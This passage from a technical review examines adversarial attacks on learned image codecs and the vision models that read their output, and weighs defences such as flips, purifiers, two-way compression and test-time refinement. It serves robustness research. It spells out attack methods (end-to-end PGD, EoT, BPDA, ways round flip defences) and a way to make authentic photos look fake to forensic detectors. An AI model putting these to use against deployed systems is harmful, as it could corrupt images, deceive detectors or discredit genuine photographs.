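Lieberman and colleagues explain the denoising with a simplified codec that has only linear layers and is trained to minimise squared error. If it can store r numbers for a picture with K colour channels, it has r/K numbers for each channel. Photographs have most of their variation in low frequencies, so training makes the codec keep the r/K lowest ones and discard the rest. On a map of all frequencies, those it keeps fill a circle of radius

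√(r / πK).

Random noise is spread over all frequencies, and the codec throws away whatever falls outside the circle.

The same model shows why good denoising is little evidence of robustness to attacks. A linear codec that discards some frequencies and copies the others can't amplify a perturbation, so the failures in the attack studies must come from what the model leaves out: nonlinear layers, rounding and the entropy model. Lieberman and colleagues say they didn't test adversarial perturbations.

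Noise removal probably also explains BOP's odd results at the highest bitrate, where its ΔSSIM is negative but its δSSIM of 0.203 is worse than most codecs'. The δ score worsens when a codec removes noise.

### Reading a ranking

Suppose a photo archive wants to use JPEG AI at its highest bitrate and has to choose between the two decoders. The overall ΔVMAF ranking favours HOP, but the figures for that bitrate favour BOP. The archive should then look at the strongest attack instead of the average. These are the results for several codecs at their highest bitrates, again under the reconstruction objective. The strongest result excludes plain MADC, whose changes are too faint to matter:

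| Codec | ΔSSIM, average attack | ΔSSIM, strongest attack | ΔPSNR, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG AI 7.1, BOP | −0.115 | −0.097 | −0.6 dB |
| MBT-2018 | −0.106 | −0.017 | −1.3 dB |
| LIC-TCM | −0.081 | 0.007 | 2.9 dB |
| Cheng2020 (anchor) | −0.008 | 0.085 | 14.7 dB |
| HiFiC | 0.050 | 0.119 | 5.6 dB |
| JPEG AI 7.1, HOP | 0.071 | 0.383 | 11.1 dB |
| QRes-VAE | 0.183 | 0.718 | 22.6 dB |

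HOP at this bitrate is the second-weakest of the benchmark's 47 versions by its strongest ΔSSIM. BOP is the best codec in this table by ΔSSIM and close to the best by ΔPSNR. Such a contrast between two versions of JPEG AI would not be apparent from any overall ranking.

Even these figures are averages over pictures for a single attack. A benchmark could instead take the worst result for each picture across all attacks before averaging.

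The "highest bitrate" also differs between codecs. HiFiC's top version has a target of about 0.45 bpp, while the top version of Cheng2020 that Liu and colleagues used averaged 0.81 bpp on clean Kodak photographs. Comparing codecs fairly would require matching their clean bitrates, or at least plotting robustness against bitrate.

The archive still has to decide what counts as damage. If it must preserve uploads exactly, including any noise, MBT-2018 does better than BOP, with a δSSIM of 0.139 compared with 0.203. If it cares more about the scene in the photograph, BOP's tendency to suppress the perturbation is an advantage. These figures apply to version 7.1 of the reference software, so the archive would need to repeat the attacks on the encoder it plans to use.

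## Effects on recognition models that read the decoded image

When a camera feeds an object detector, the detector's output matters more than how the decoded image looks. The detector may still recognise a car in a badly damaged image, and it may make errors on an image that looks perfect. Rankings by image quality can't show how safe a codec is for this use, so researchers have also measured the errors of vision models directly, using three kinds of attack.

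### Three attacks on one pipeline

If F is the vision model that reads the decoded picture, the whole pipeline computes F(C(x')). The attacks differ in what the attacker wants to go wrong:

- In a quality attack, the attacker tries to make C(x') a bad copy of x' and ignores F.
- In an end-to-end attack, the attacker tries to make F(C(x')) wrong, using gradients computed through both the codec and the vision model.
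- In a classifier-only attack, the attacker tries to make F(x') wrong and ignores the codec, which then acts as a filter and may remove the perturbation.

The tester records the accuracy of F(C(x')) in every case, so it is easy to mistake one kind of result for another.

*Keep It Real* includes all three. The classifier was ResNet-50, a widely used network, and the pictures came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These are the accuracies after 10 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255:

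| Codec | No attack | Quality attack | Classifier-only attack | End-to-end, codec's own gradients | End-to-end, imitation's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 hyperprior codec | 78.7% | 78.7% | 27.2% | 78.7% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 55.4% | 56.8% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 51.6% | 57.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 37.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 49.4% | 57.4% | 23.9% | 26.6% |
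| JPEG | 70.3% | 64.8% | 60.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

CRDR is a codec with a control for how realistic its output looks. For the last column, the researchers trained a separate network to imitate each codec. The picture still passes through the real codec, but the attacker takes the gradients from the imitation. (The researchers call the classifier-only attack "black-box", although the attacker has full access to the classifier.)

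On every codec except the hyperprior codec, the quality and classifier-only attacks lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points, while the better of the two end-to-end attacks lowered it by 37 to 70 points. A codec that looks safe in tests with the first two kinds of attack can therefore offer almost no protection against the third.

JPEG lost 5.5 points under the quality attack even though its fixed transform can't enlarge a perturbation much. The classifier was probably reacting to the added noise itself. A control with random noise of the same size would show how much of each loss the codec didn't cause.

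The hyperprior codec seems to withstand the end-to-end attack completely until the attacker switches to the imitation's gradients. The researchers attribute this to gradient masking: harmful perturbations exist, but the codec's gradients don't point towards them. When they replaced those gradients with random numbers, the attack did about as badly as before. The masking may come from their implementation, because Liang and colleagues attacked five codecs end to end, including one of the same design, and accuracy averaged only 0.4%. It therefore can't have been above 2% for any one of the five.

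### How much do quality attacks mislead vision models?

Bychkov and colleagues ran the broadest test of quality attacks. They perturbed images using the reconstruction objective and gave the decoded images to three vision models. ResNet-50 classified ImageNet photographs, YOLO11 detected objects in COCO photographs, and Depth Anything V2 estimated distances in KITTI driving scenes.

These are some of the changes in score from clean to attacked pictures, in percentage points, averaged over all attacks. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. Box overlap measures how well the detector's boxes fit the objects.

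| Codec version | Classification accuracy | Detection F1 | Box overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRes-VAE, highest bitrate | −18.7 | −17.3 | −19.5 |
| CDC, most affected version | −6.9 | −7.0 | −2.0 |
| HiFiC, lowest bitrate | −6.1 | −6.5 | −16.1 |
| Cheng2020 (anchor), highest bitrate | −5.7 | −8.1 | −7.3 |
| ELIC, middle bitrate | −4.0 | +4.3 | −1.6 |
| LIC-TCM, highest bitrate | +2.1 | −7.1 | −1.0 |
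| MBT-2018, highest bitrate | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Average of all 38 versions | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.9 |

In Bychkov and colleagues' results, detection F1 fell slightly less on average than classification accuracy did, and F1 rose on 14 of the 38 versions. These figures don't support their conclusion that classification and depth estimation are robust to these attacks while detection suffers significantly.

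The detector's scores changed slightly more than the classifier's, by an average of 2.9 points in either direction compared with 2.4. But there is no reason to expect an attack on picture quality to improve detection, so the gains roughly indicate how noisy the test is. The largest gain in F1 was 4.5 points, and most of the losses were smaller than that. The table has no margins of error, which would help separate real losses from noise.

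The loss on the largest QRes-VAE model is far too large to be noise of this kind, and it appears in all three tasks. That model also produced some of the worst images in the main benchmark. The losses on Cheng2020 (anchor) at its highest bitrate fit the same pattern. A quality attack can therefore mislead a vision model, but mostly when the codec breaks down badly. Bychkov and colleagues, however, name ELIC's perturbations as the most effective against the classifier, although accuracy rose on two of ELIC's three versions.

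The downstream results omit all eight versions of JPEG AI in the benchmark, which limits what a JPEG AI user can learn from this test. In the printed formula, the vision model's input is the attacked picture x' itself, whereas the text describes decoded pictures. The text is probably right, since the biggest losses occur on codecs that decode badly, but anyone repeating the test should check the code.

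### Attacking the classifier through the codec

Liang and colleagues reached their 0.4% with PGD at 8/255, in 40 steps of one brightness level each. They attacked ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer-based classifier, using photographs from a 2017 contest on adversarial attacks. The result is startling compared with the benchmark's average loss of 1.7 points, but the attacker's aim explains most of the difference.

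Suppose that the classifier's score for the right answer exceeds its next-highest score by some gap. For a small change r in the decoded picture, the gap changes by about

w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where w holds the sensitivity of the gap to each pixel value. An end-to-end attacker knows w and can choose the sign of every change so that all the terms reduce the gap. In a quality attack, the signs have no particular relation to w, so most of the terms cancel. If all the sensitivities are equally large and the signs are random, aligned changes move the gap about √n times as far. ResNet-50 usually reads pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388.

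Real coding errors are not random, and a large enough error hides the object. The calculation still explains why a recognition model's label can stay the same when the decoded picture is visibly worse, yet change when the picture looks normal.

The codec is also much less of an obstacle when attacking a classifier than when attacking image quality, because the attacker doesn't need an input that the codec fails to reproduce. They can add a perturbation that the codec reproduces faithfully and that misleads the classifier. Sui, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations*, likewise attribute the vulnerability of their pipeline mainly to the classifier.

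*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on attacked pictures without any codec. Ten signed gradient steps with the same 8/255 budget left ResNet-50 with 4% accuracy and ViT-B/16 with 1%. Accuracy near zero through a codec therefore doesn't show that the codec made anything worse. The codec did matter in Liang and colleagues' attack, because the errors appeared only after compression. A service that ran the same classifier on the upload would find nothing wrong.

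Sui and colleagues found a weaker effect with a perturbation budget twice as large, 16/255. They tested ResNet-20, a small classifier with 91.25% accuracy on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories. An end-to-end attack through the Cheng2020 codec reduced accuracy to 18.75% at the lowest of six quality levels and 5.53% at the highest.

Picture size is one likely reason. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 pixel values, so the factor in the calculation above would be 55 instead of 388, and the attacker has fewer small changes to add together. Sui and colleagues also used at most 20 steps, and the lowest quality level discards much of the detail that could conceal a perturbation.

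### When the attacker doesn't know the quality level

In practice, an attacker may know the codec but not the quality setting. Sui and colleagues attacked Cheng2020 at one level and decoded the results at another, with a budget of 4/255 and 10 steps. These are some of the accuracies:

| Level attacked | Read at level 1 | Read at level 2 | Read at level 4 | Read at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.7% | 37.9% | 76.1% | 85.7% |
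| 4 | 48.7% | 56.9% | 37.3% | 66.3% |
| 6 | 49.6% | 60.2% | 58.0% | 32.5% |

An attack works best at the level it was computed for and weakens at levels further away. A perturbation computed at level 1 left the classifier with 87.2% accuracy at level 6, close to its normal performance. In attacks on picture quality, by contrast, perturbations computed at low bitrates stayed effective at higher ones. Perhaps a perturbation computed at level 1 depends on the heavy distortion there, which mostly disappears at higher levels as the codec reproduces its input more closely. The attack may not explain all of the low accuracy at level 1, because heavy compression of such small pictures probably causes errors by itself.

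To cover all the levels, Sui and colleagues attack two at once. They first train several copies of the codec at different quality settings and measure how well an attack on each works against the others. They fit a smooth curve to each copy's success rates, then choose the pair for which

∫ max(curve A, curve B) dq

is largest, where q is the quality level. In other words, they look for two levels that between them cover as much of the range as possible.

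At 4/255, the chosen pair reduced average accuracy over the six levels to 46.8%, compared with 53.3% for random pairs. The gain came entirely from the four higher levels; at the two lowest, random pairs did slightly better. The single attack computed on level 6 left average accuracy at 50.7%, even though that average includes level 6 itself. When the target was the 2018 hyperprior codec instead of Cheng2020, the method also raised the average success rate by 6.5 to 8.2 points over random pairs.

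A tester who doesn't know a product's bitrate should therefore attack several bitrates together. Including the lowest one, which made sense for picture quality, isn't enough for a classifier. Neither Sui and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues attacked an object detector this way or tested JPEG AI.

### The codec as a filter

People were compressing images to protect classifiers before most learned codecs existed. As Räber and colleagues recount, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy reported in 2016 that JPEG compression undid some adversarial perturbations, even at the fairly high quality setting of 75. A year later, Shin and Song got past this defense with the differentiable rounding described earlier.

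Räber and colleagues wanted to know whether learned codecs make better filters. The argument for them is that a codec trained to keep what people notice should discard a faint perturbation without adding the blocky artefacts that confuse classifiers. They used Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with 3,925 test pictures in ten easily distinguished categories, and attacked with 10 steps of I-FGSM. These are the accuracies at 8/255:

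| Filter | Bits per pixel | ResNet-50, classifier-only | ResNet-50, end-to-end | ViT-B/16, classifier-only | ViT-B/16, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | – | 1% | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.78 | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 0.14 | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 0.15 | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

When the attacker ignored the filter, the learned codecs restored nearly all the accuracy on both classifiers, while JPEG did so only on ResNet-50. However, JPEG used more than five times the bitrate, and heavier compression removes more noise. At quality 10, or 0.48 bpp, JPEG kept ViT-B/16 at 92.5% accuracy under the same attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1 point. Much of the learned codecs' apparent advantage therefore comes from their heavier compression.

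A codec that copies its input well also copies the adversarial perturbation. HiFiC's quality levels show the same pattern. On ViT-B/16, its lowest-bitrate version kept 98% accuracy and its highest-bitrate version 87%. The hyperprior codec in *Keep It Real* barely affected accuracy on clean pictures, but it let through enough of a classifier-only attack to reduce accuracy to 27%.

Filtering lowers accuracy when the task is harder. ResNet-50 normally classifies about 80% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but *Keep It Real* reports only 61.5% for unattacked photographs filtered through HiFiC. This drop doesn't show up on Imagenette because its ten categories are so easy to tell apart. Speed is less of a problem, since ELIC and HiFiC raised the time per picture from 5 to 14 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

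End-to-end attacks undo most of the protection. Räber and colleagues tried to recover it by repeatedly compressing and decompressing each picture. Five rounds of JPEG kept ResNet-50 above 90% accuracy on Imagenette under perturbations of 8/255, even though the attacker's gradients passed through every round. But *Keep It Real*, by the same four researchers, attributes most of that gain to gradient masking. Accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker computed gradients through fewer rounds than the defender used.

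### Does realism make an attack harder?

The four researchers' revised explanation is that realism matters more than compression. A codec's output is realistic if, taken as a whole, its decoded pictures are statistically hard to tell from natural photographs. Each one need not match its original exactly. Codecs of this kind train on an extended loss,

L = R + λ · D − β · realism,

where a larger β favours natural-looking texture over an exact copy. The researchers suggest two ways in which this could protect a classifier. Realistic pictures resemble the ones it trained on, and the texture that the codec invents may cover up the perturbation.

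HiFiC and the hyperprior codec make a poor comparison because they differ in far more than realism. CRDR and another codec, MRIC, offer a better one, since each has a realism setting within a single network. These are the end-to-end results for CRDR on 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

| PGD steps | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
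| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 2.4% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

High realism improves accuracy in every row. Part of this benefit is unrelated to attacks, since the classifier is also more accurate on clean images (62.0% compared with 46.1%). The advantage remains after adjusting for that difference. At 4/255 and 400 steps, the classifier keeps 31% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism.

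The number of attack steps matters as much as the realism. At 8/255, going from 10 steps to 400 reduces the high-realism result from 24.4% to 6.5%. At 16/255, 400 steps reduce it to 1.3%. Most results in the paper, including those for MRIC, use only 10 steps, so the absolute figures overstate robustness.

The researchers also checked whether realism merely masks the gradients. They plotted the classifier's loss around attacked images, since a jagged surface would suggest masking. The surface was much rougher with CRDR than without it, but about equally rough at both realism settings. They also attacked the high-realism version with gradients from other realism settings, which lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Both checks support the claim that the difference between the settings is real, even if CRDR as a whole masks some gradients.

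A better attack could still narrow the gap. Diffusion codecs produce the most realistic images, so they would be the strongest test of the theory, but the study left them out because of the computation required. Placing CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that other teams had already hardened against attacks reduced the accuracy of every one, so adding a realistic codec doesn't help every system.

### Noise added after compression

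Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, report that compression makes classifiers easier to attack. This sounds like a contradiction of the filter studies, but their attacker acts at a different point. The picture is compressed first, and the attacker then adds noise to the result:

F(C(x) + η) instead of F(C(x + δ)).

Evans and colleagues describe this as an attack on compressed representations. For JPEG, though, they add the noise to the pixels after decoding the file, so the codec cannot remove it. Their other two methods, PCA and PatchSVD, keep only a picture's strongest patterns, and none of the three is a learned codec.

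The same paper confirms the filtering effect by reversing the order of attack and compression. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, noise from a single gradient step reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-18 from 79.3% to 23.4%. Compressing the attacked pictures with JPEG raised accuracy to 45.9%, but when the noise was added after JPEG compression, accuracy was only 8.5%.

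The size of the amplification is harder to establish. The paper gives 23.4% in one place and 10.0% in another for what appears to be the same attack without compression. Evans and colleagues say that the budgets were identical, but their list of default settings gives PGD a budget of 2/255 and 5 steps without compression, and about 5/255 and 10 steps after JPEG. A separate table does compare equal budgets on CIFAR-100:

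| Budget | One step, no compression | One step after JPEG | PGD, no compression | PGD after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 28.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |

Here the amplification is at most 6.4 points, and for the one-step attack it shrinks as the budget grows. JPEG's own damage to the images could account for it. On ImageNet, JPEG at quality 25 alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.1% to 66.3%, so the model already misclassified some images before any noise was added, and others were presumably close to being misclassified. The effect still matters to someone running a classifier, but attributing it to JPEG's own damage is a weaker claim than calling it amplification.

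Evans and colleagues attribute the effect to a shrinking of the region around each picture where the classifier gives the right answer. To measure this, they varied 100 correctly classified pictures in two directions each and found that fewer of the variants kept the right label at lower JPEG quality. However, they compressed the pictures after varying them, and in their own attack test, compression helped when applied in that order.

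The paper's mathematical argument also has a problem. If the classifier's scores can change by at most K times the size of a perturbation, a picture with a gap of m is safe from any perturbation smaller than m/K. The safe distance is therefore at least m/K, but the paper presents m/K as the maximum. A smaller gap weakens the guarantee but doesn't prove that an attack will succeed.

The filter studies and the amplifier study are compatible because compression can remove noise already in the picture and can also lower a classifier's confidence before new noise is added. For the camera in the earlier example, exploiting the second effect requires an attacker who can change pixels between the decoder and the detector, and that attacker doesn't need to defeat the codec.

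### Authentic pictures that look fake

JPEG AI can also mislead recognition models without an attack. Forensic models are most at risk because they rely on faint statistical traces that viewers can't see. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues, 2024) tested deepfake detectors, which estimate whether a neural network generated an image, and splicing detectors, which map the areas pasted in from another photograph.

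The researchers compressed the original test images of several leading detectors with the JPEG AI reference software at a range of bitrates, then ran the detectors again. The detectors tended to give authentic photographs scores typical of deepfakes. The maps meant to locate spliced regions missed pasted areas and marked genuine ones. Both problems worsened with stronger compression, even though the images still looked good. Ordinary JPEG compression had roughly the opposite effect on the detectors.

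The likely cause is that JPEG AI's decoder, like many image generators, enlarges a small grid of values step by step, and each enlargement leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. A detector that has learned to treat such patterns as a sign of generation will find them in any JPEG AI picture. Splicing detectors probably do worse for a related reason. They look for an area whose traces differ from the rest, and compression covers the whole picture with new traces.

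Even a moderate rise in false alarms can make a detector useless. Suppose a news agency checks 10,000 pictures, of which 200 are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of the fakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of the authentic pictures, about 65% of its warnings are correct. If JPEG AI compression raised that rate to 20%, only about 8% would be. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

The weakness would also be easy to exploit, because it doesn't require computing a perturbation. Someone who wanted to cast doubt on an authentic photograph could save it as a small JPEG AI file and cite the detector's result. In a preliminary experiment, Cannas and colleagues found that adding JPEG AI pictures to a detector's training data may reduce the errors. The added pictures would have to cover a range of bitrates, since the errors depend strongly on compression, and probably different encoders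 too.

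## Defences added around a finished codec

Retraining a codec takes data and computing time, and the decoders in a standard can't change every time someone finds a new attack. An easier option is to keep the trained weights and add processing around the codec. Lu and colleagues class such measures as inference-time defences, as opposed to changes in a codec's architecture or training. Some alter the picture before encoding and undo the change after decoding. Others clean the picture before encoding, or compress several versions and keep the best.

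### Flips, shifts and clean-up networks

Bychkov and colleagues write a defended codec as

g(x) = T⁻¹( C( T(x) ) ),

where T changes the picture before compression and T⁻¹ reverses the change afterwards. Their benchmark includes nine defences. The times are for preparing one Kodak-sized photograph:

| Defence | What it does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | Reverses the rows and columns, which turns the picture upside down | 0.8 ms |
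| Random roll | Shifts the picture along one axis and wraps the overflow round to the other side | 0.5 ms |
| Random rotation | Pads the picture and turns it by up to 359 degrees | 4.2 ms |
| Random colour reorder | Swaps the red, green and blue channels | 0.4 ms |
| Random ensemble | Chains ten random rolls, rotations and colour swaps | 0.5 ms |
| Geometric self-ensemble | Compresses eight flipped or turned versions and keeps the most faithful | 200 ms |
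| MPRNet | Restores the picture with a network built to repair damaged photographs | 52 ms |
| DISCO | Rebuilds each pixel from features of its neighbourhood | 173 ms |
| DiffPure | Cleans the picture with a diffusion model | 307 ms |

(The random ensemble's time looks wrong, since a single rotation takes 4.2 ms.)

Flipping an image before compression may leave an adversarial perturbation no more harmful than ordinary faint noise. The attacker tuned each pixel to the particular weights it would pass through, and the flip changes how the pixels line up with those weights. The codec still compresses the photograph about as well upside down as upright.

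Some rolls are less useful. The encoder halves the width and height four times, so in a purely convolutional codec a 16-pixel shift moves every latent value by one position without changing it. The hyperprior is four times coarser, so the full period is 64 pixels. About one roll in 64 should therefore leave the perturbation working everywhere except near the edges and the seam. Colour swaps and rotations disturb the perturbation more, but they also produce pictures unlike the training photographs, and rotating by an arbitrary angle blurs the picture slightly.

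The receiver has to reverse all these changes, so the file must record any random choices. The last three defences in the table are purification methods. They leave the receiver nothing to reverse, so their files work with any decoder. DiffPure adds enough random noise to mask a faint perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and the perturbation together. Any real detail that a purifier removes cannot be recovered, so purification is unsuitable for an archive that must keep exactly what it receives.

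DISCO had the best average ΔVMAF in the benchmark. DiffPure's results were more consistent, without the extreme failures that remained under other defences. The plain flip also did well and was almost 400 times faster than DiffPure. But ΔVMAF compares the two decoded pictures only with each other, so it can miss damage that a defence does to both.

Plots of SSIM against file size for the 2018 hyperprior codec and ELIC are less encouraging. In many cases, the undefended codec gave a better trade-off than the defended one, even on attacked pictures. Bychkov and colleagues explain that purifiers add their own artefacts, which can lower quality and make files larger. The scoring may also contribute, because it counts removing the perturbation as an error.

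The paper is inconsistent about random rotation. According to its main text, rotation harms clean pictures and limits any gain in robustness, but its appendix lists rotation among the most effective defences, along with the self-ensemble and DiffPure. The two passages use different measures, but that doesn't resolve the conflict, because the appendix measures fidelity to the input, which blur from rotation should lower. Until someone repeats the test, there is no good basis for choosing rotation over a flip.

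### Did the attacks account for the defences?

Bychkov and colleagues call their attacks adaptive, and their formula for the attacker's objective includes the defended codec g. However, the result for the flip makes it doubtful that every test used this objective.

Suppose the defence F flips the picture upside down before the codec C and flips the output back, so that the defended codec is g(x') = F(C(F(x'))). An attacker who knows this can turn the photograph upside down, attack the undefended codec with it, and turn the attacked picture back. The defence flips the picture again, so the codec receives exactly the input that the attacker prepared. Flipping only moves pixels, so it does not enlarge the perturbation. Against this attacker, the defended codec is exactly as weak on a photograph as the undefended codec is on the same photograph upside down. Averaged over many photographs, the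 flip should make almost no difference.

The benchmark nevertheless found the flip effective. The paper attributes this to perturbations that "don't transfer" to the flipped picture, which is what happens when the attacker ignores the flip. The paper doesn't explain how the attacks computed gradients through the purifiers or handled random choices, so these are best treated as gray-box results.

The same reasoning applies to any fixed, reversible rearrangement of pixels or colours. A self-ensemble is harder to defeat, because the attacker needs a single picture that fails in all eight orientations. The attacker can still optimise for this by maximising the smallest of the eight losses, which takes about eight times as much computation per step.

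Purifiers can't be inverted so simply, but a standard shortcut is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real purifier in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. This is reasonable because a purifier's output closely resembles its input. The straight-through estimator for rounding uses the same idea.

### Two-way compression

Randomness takes away the attacker's certainty. If the encoder draws a new transform for every picture, the attacker can't tailor the perturbation to it and has to find one that works for many transforms at once, within the same budget. The usual method is expectation over transformation (EoT). At each step, the attacker draws m transforms and follows the gradient of the average loss,

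(1/m) · [ L(g₁(x')) + … + L(gₘ(x')) ],

where each gᵢ is the codec with one of the drawn transforms.

Always applying a random transform would make clean pictures worse. Song, Choi and Han (2024), in *A Training-Free Defense Framework for Robust Learned Image Compression*, avoid this by compressing each picture twice, once unchanged and once after a random transform. The encoder decodes both versions, reverses the transform, and computes the ordinary training loss for each against the received picture. It stores the version with the lower loss, so the defence never raises a clean picture's loss.

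Each transform combines one of 8 orientations, one of 4,225 ways of stretching the picture by up to 64 pixels in each direction, and one of 4,225 ways of shifting it by the same amounts. This gives about 143 million transforms. Identifying one takes 28 bits, which adds only 0.0004 bpp to a 256 × 256-pixel picture.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images of that size. They attacked the high-bitrate versions of three codecs (MBT-2018 with and without its context model, and the anchor version of Cheng2020) with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 4/255. The main tests targeted file size. Two-way compression reduced the damage on all three codecs and left results on clean images almost unchanged. An EoT attack with 24 transforms per step did more harm than one that ignored the defence, most clearly on Cheng2020, but the defended codecs still did much better than the undefended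 ones.

Two of their example pictures give an idea of the scale:

| Attack | Clean picture | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 0.60 bpp, 38.9 dB | 13.18 bpp, 35.5 dB | 0.68 bpp, 35.7 dB |
| Picture quality | 0.33 bpp, 39.3 dB | 0.45 bpp, 10.0 dB | 0.42 bpp, 35.7 dB |

More candidates should help further. If a perturbation defeats the unchanged version and survives each random transform with probability p, all K candidates, including the unchanged version, fail with probability pᴷ⁻¹, provided that the draws are independent for that picture. When p is 20%, the probability is 20% for two candidates and 4% for three. In practice, using three or ten candidates instead of two brought only small gains, and Song and colleagues consider two sufficient.

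The increase in encoding time is proportionally smaller for codecs that are already slow. On one graphics card, encoding time rose from 22 to 39 milliseconds for MBT-2018 without its context model. For the other two codecs, whose context models already made encoding slow, it rose by 4% and 10% from about 0.76 seconds.

The EoT attack may have been weaker than necessary. As described, it draws its 24 transforms at random from the whole set. Over 50 steps, the chance of ever drawing the unchanged picture is about 1 in 119,000, yet the encoder always tries that version. A perturbation that works after many random transforms probably works without one too, but a better attack would include the unchanged picture at every step. It would also maximise the expected value of the smaller loss, since the encoder stores the version with that loss.

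Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows all the candidate transforms can bypass this defence. They don't report testing this, and the EoT results suggest it would take more effort than they imply.

An attacker can also try again. If a perturbed picture gets through 2% of the time, 35 uploads give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds. This matters little if the attacker wants to raise storage costs, because one large file among 35 is tolerable, but it matters more if the attacker needs only one picture to decode wrongly. Deriving the random choice from the picture's contents would give the same picture the same choice on every upload, but the attacker could then predict that choice unless the calculation also used a secret key.

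### Repairing the picture during encoding

Two-way compression works because a codec is supposed to return the picture it received, so the encoder can check its result against that picture. A classifier's defender can't make a similar check, because they don't know the right label for an attacked picture. Test-time refinement makes fuller use of the check by having the encoder compute how to change the input so that it compresses better, instead of comparing a few random versions.

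Developers first used such refinement to improve compression of ordinary pictures. Wu and colleagues were the first to try it as a defence for codecs, calling it online updating. Their encoder starts from the received picture and adjusts its pixels over many gradient steps to lower the training loss. The codec's weights and decoder stay the same.

The tests assumed an attacker who didn't know about the refinement. On codecs with separately trained weights for each quality level, refinement worked about as well as adversarial training, or slightly better. One test combined an attacked hyperprior with clean latent values to measure how much of the file growth came from the hyperprior. On MBT-2018, this combination took 13.5 bpp without a defence and 0.47 bpp after refinement. Refinement worked less well on the two variable-rate codecs because their gradients were unstable. HiFi-VRIC still took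 2.9 bpp, down from 16.6, and Song2021 hardly improved, from 3.16 to 3.14.

Liang and colleagues found that most of these steps are unnecessary. In one example, they attacked a Kodak photograph on DCAE with 400 steps of PGD, then refined it at several step sizes. With large steps, one or two restored nearly all the quality that 100 steps could. Based on this result, they suggest that harmful inputs form a thin tube.

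Their method is called fast test-time refinement (FTTR). In the main tests it works like this:

1. Add random noise of up to 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels, to the received picture x'.
2. Compress and decompress the result, and compute the refinement loss, bpp + 1000 · MSE − 50 · MS-SSIM, with x' as the reference.
3. Work back through the codec to find which direction lowers this loss at each pixel value.
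4. Move every pixel value 10 levels in that direction, and limit the total change from x' to 10 levels.
5. Encode the refined picture.

After the random start, about half the pixel values end up changed by the full limit and the rest by less. The typical change is therefore about 8 levels, which gives the refined picture a PSNR of just under 30 dB relative to the one the encoder received. This loss of fidelity is worth accepting if the codec would otherwise have produced a ruined picture, but not for a clean photograph that it already reproduces at 35 dB.

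The practical version therefore ends with a check that discards the refinement unless it lowers the loss, so the loss can never exceed the undefended codec's. Liang and colleagues conclude that refinement reduces the set of harmful inputs, while other defences only change which inputs are harmful.

The guarantee applies only to the combined loss, so a file could still grow if the picture improved enough to compensate. The size of any fall in the loss isn't guaranteed either, and an attacker could look for inputs on which one step achieves little. Liang and colleagues switched the check off in their experiments to show the effect of the refinement alone, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results. Experiments are needed to measure how well the method resists a determined attacker.

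### Attacking the refinement

Unlike Wu and colleagues, Liang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the defence. They used two methods of computing gradients. BPDA treats the refinement as the identity in the backward pass. The other method, Unroll, differentiates through the refinement step itself. With the attacker's picture x' and the refinement r(x') that the encoder adds, the derivative of the refined picture is

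I + ∂r/∂x',

where I is the identity matrix. BPDA drops the second term. Unroll includes it, which requires second derivatives of the refinement loss and much more computation.

Unroll's gradients are another approximation, although Liang and colleagues describe them as exact. The refinement uses only the sign of a gradient, and that sign is constant except where it flips, so the true value of ∂r/∂x' is zero almost everywhere. This makes BPDA's gradient the exact one, although it doesn't show where the sign flips. Unroll replaces the sign function with a straight line of slope 1, so the size of its second term depends on the arbitrary scale of the refinement loss. Doubling that loss would leave the signs, and therefore the defence, unchanged, but it would double Unroll's second term.

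A tester could replace the sign with a smooth curve such as tanh(∇L/τ) and adjust τ until the attack works best. The published results give some reason to try this, because Unroll did slightly less damage than the cheaper BPDA. These are the averages over five codecs at 16/255, with separate attacks on quality and file size:

| Measure | No defence | FTTR, BPDA attack | FTTR, Unroll attack |
|---|---|---|---|
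| PSNR | 9.90 dB | 24.58 dB | 25.00 dB |
| Bits per pixel, all five codecs | 17.97 | 11.83 | 11.57 |
| Bits per pixel, DCAE | 14.29 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| Bits per pixel, other four (calculated) | 18.9 | 14.5 | 14.1 |

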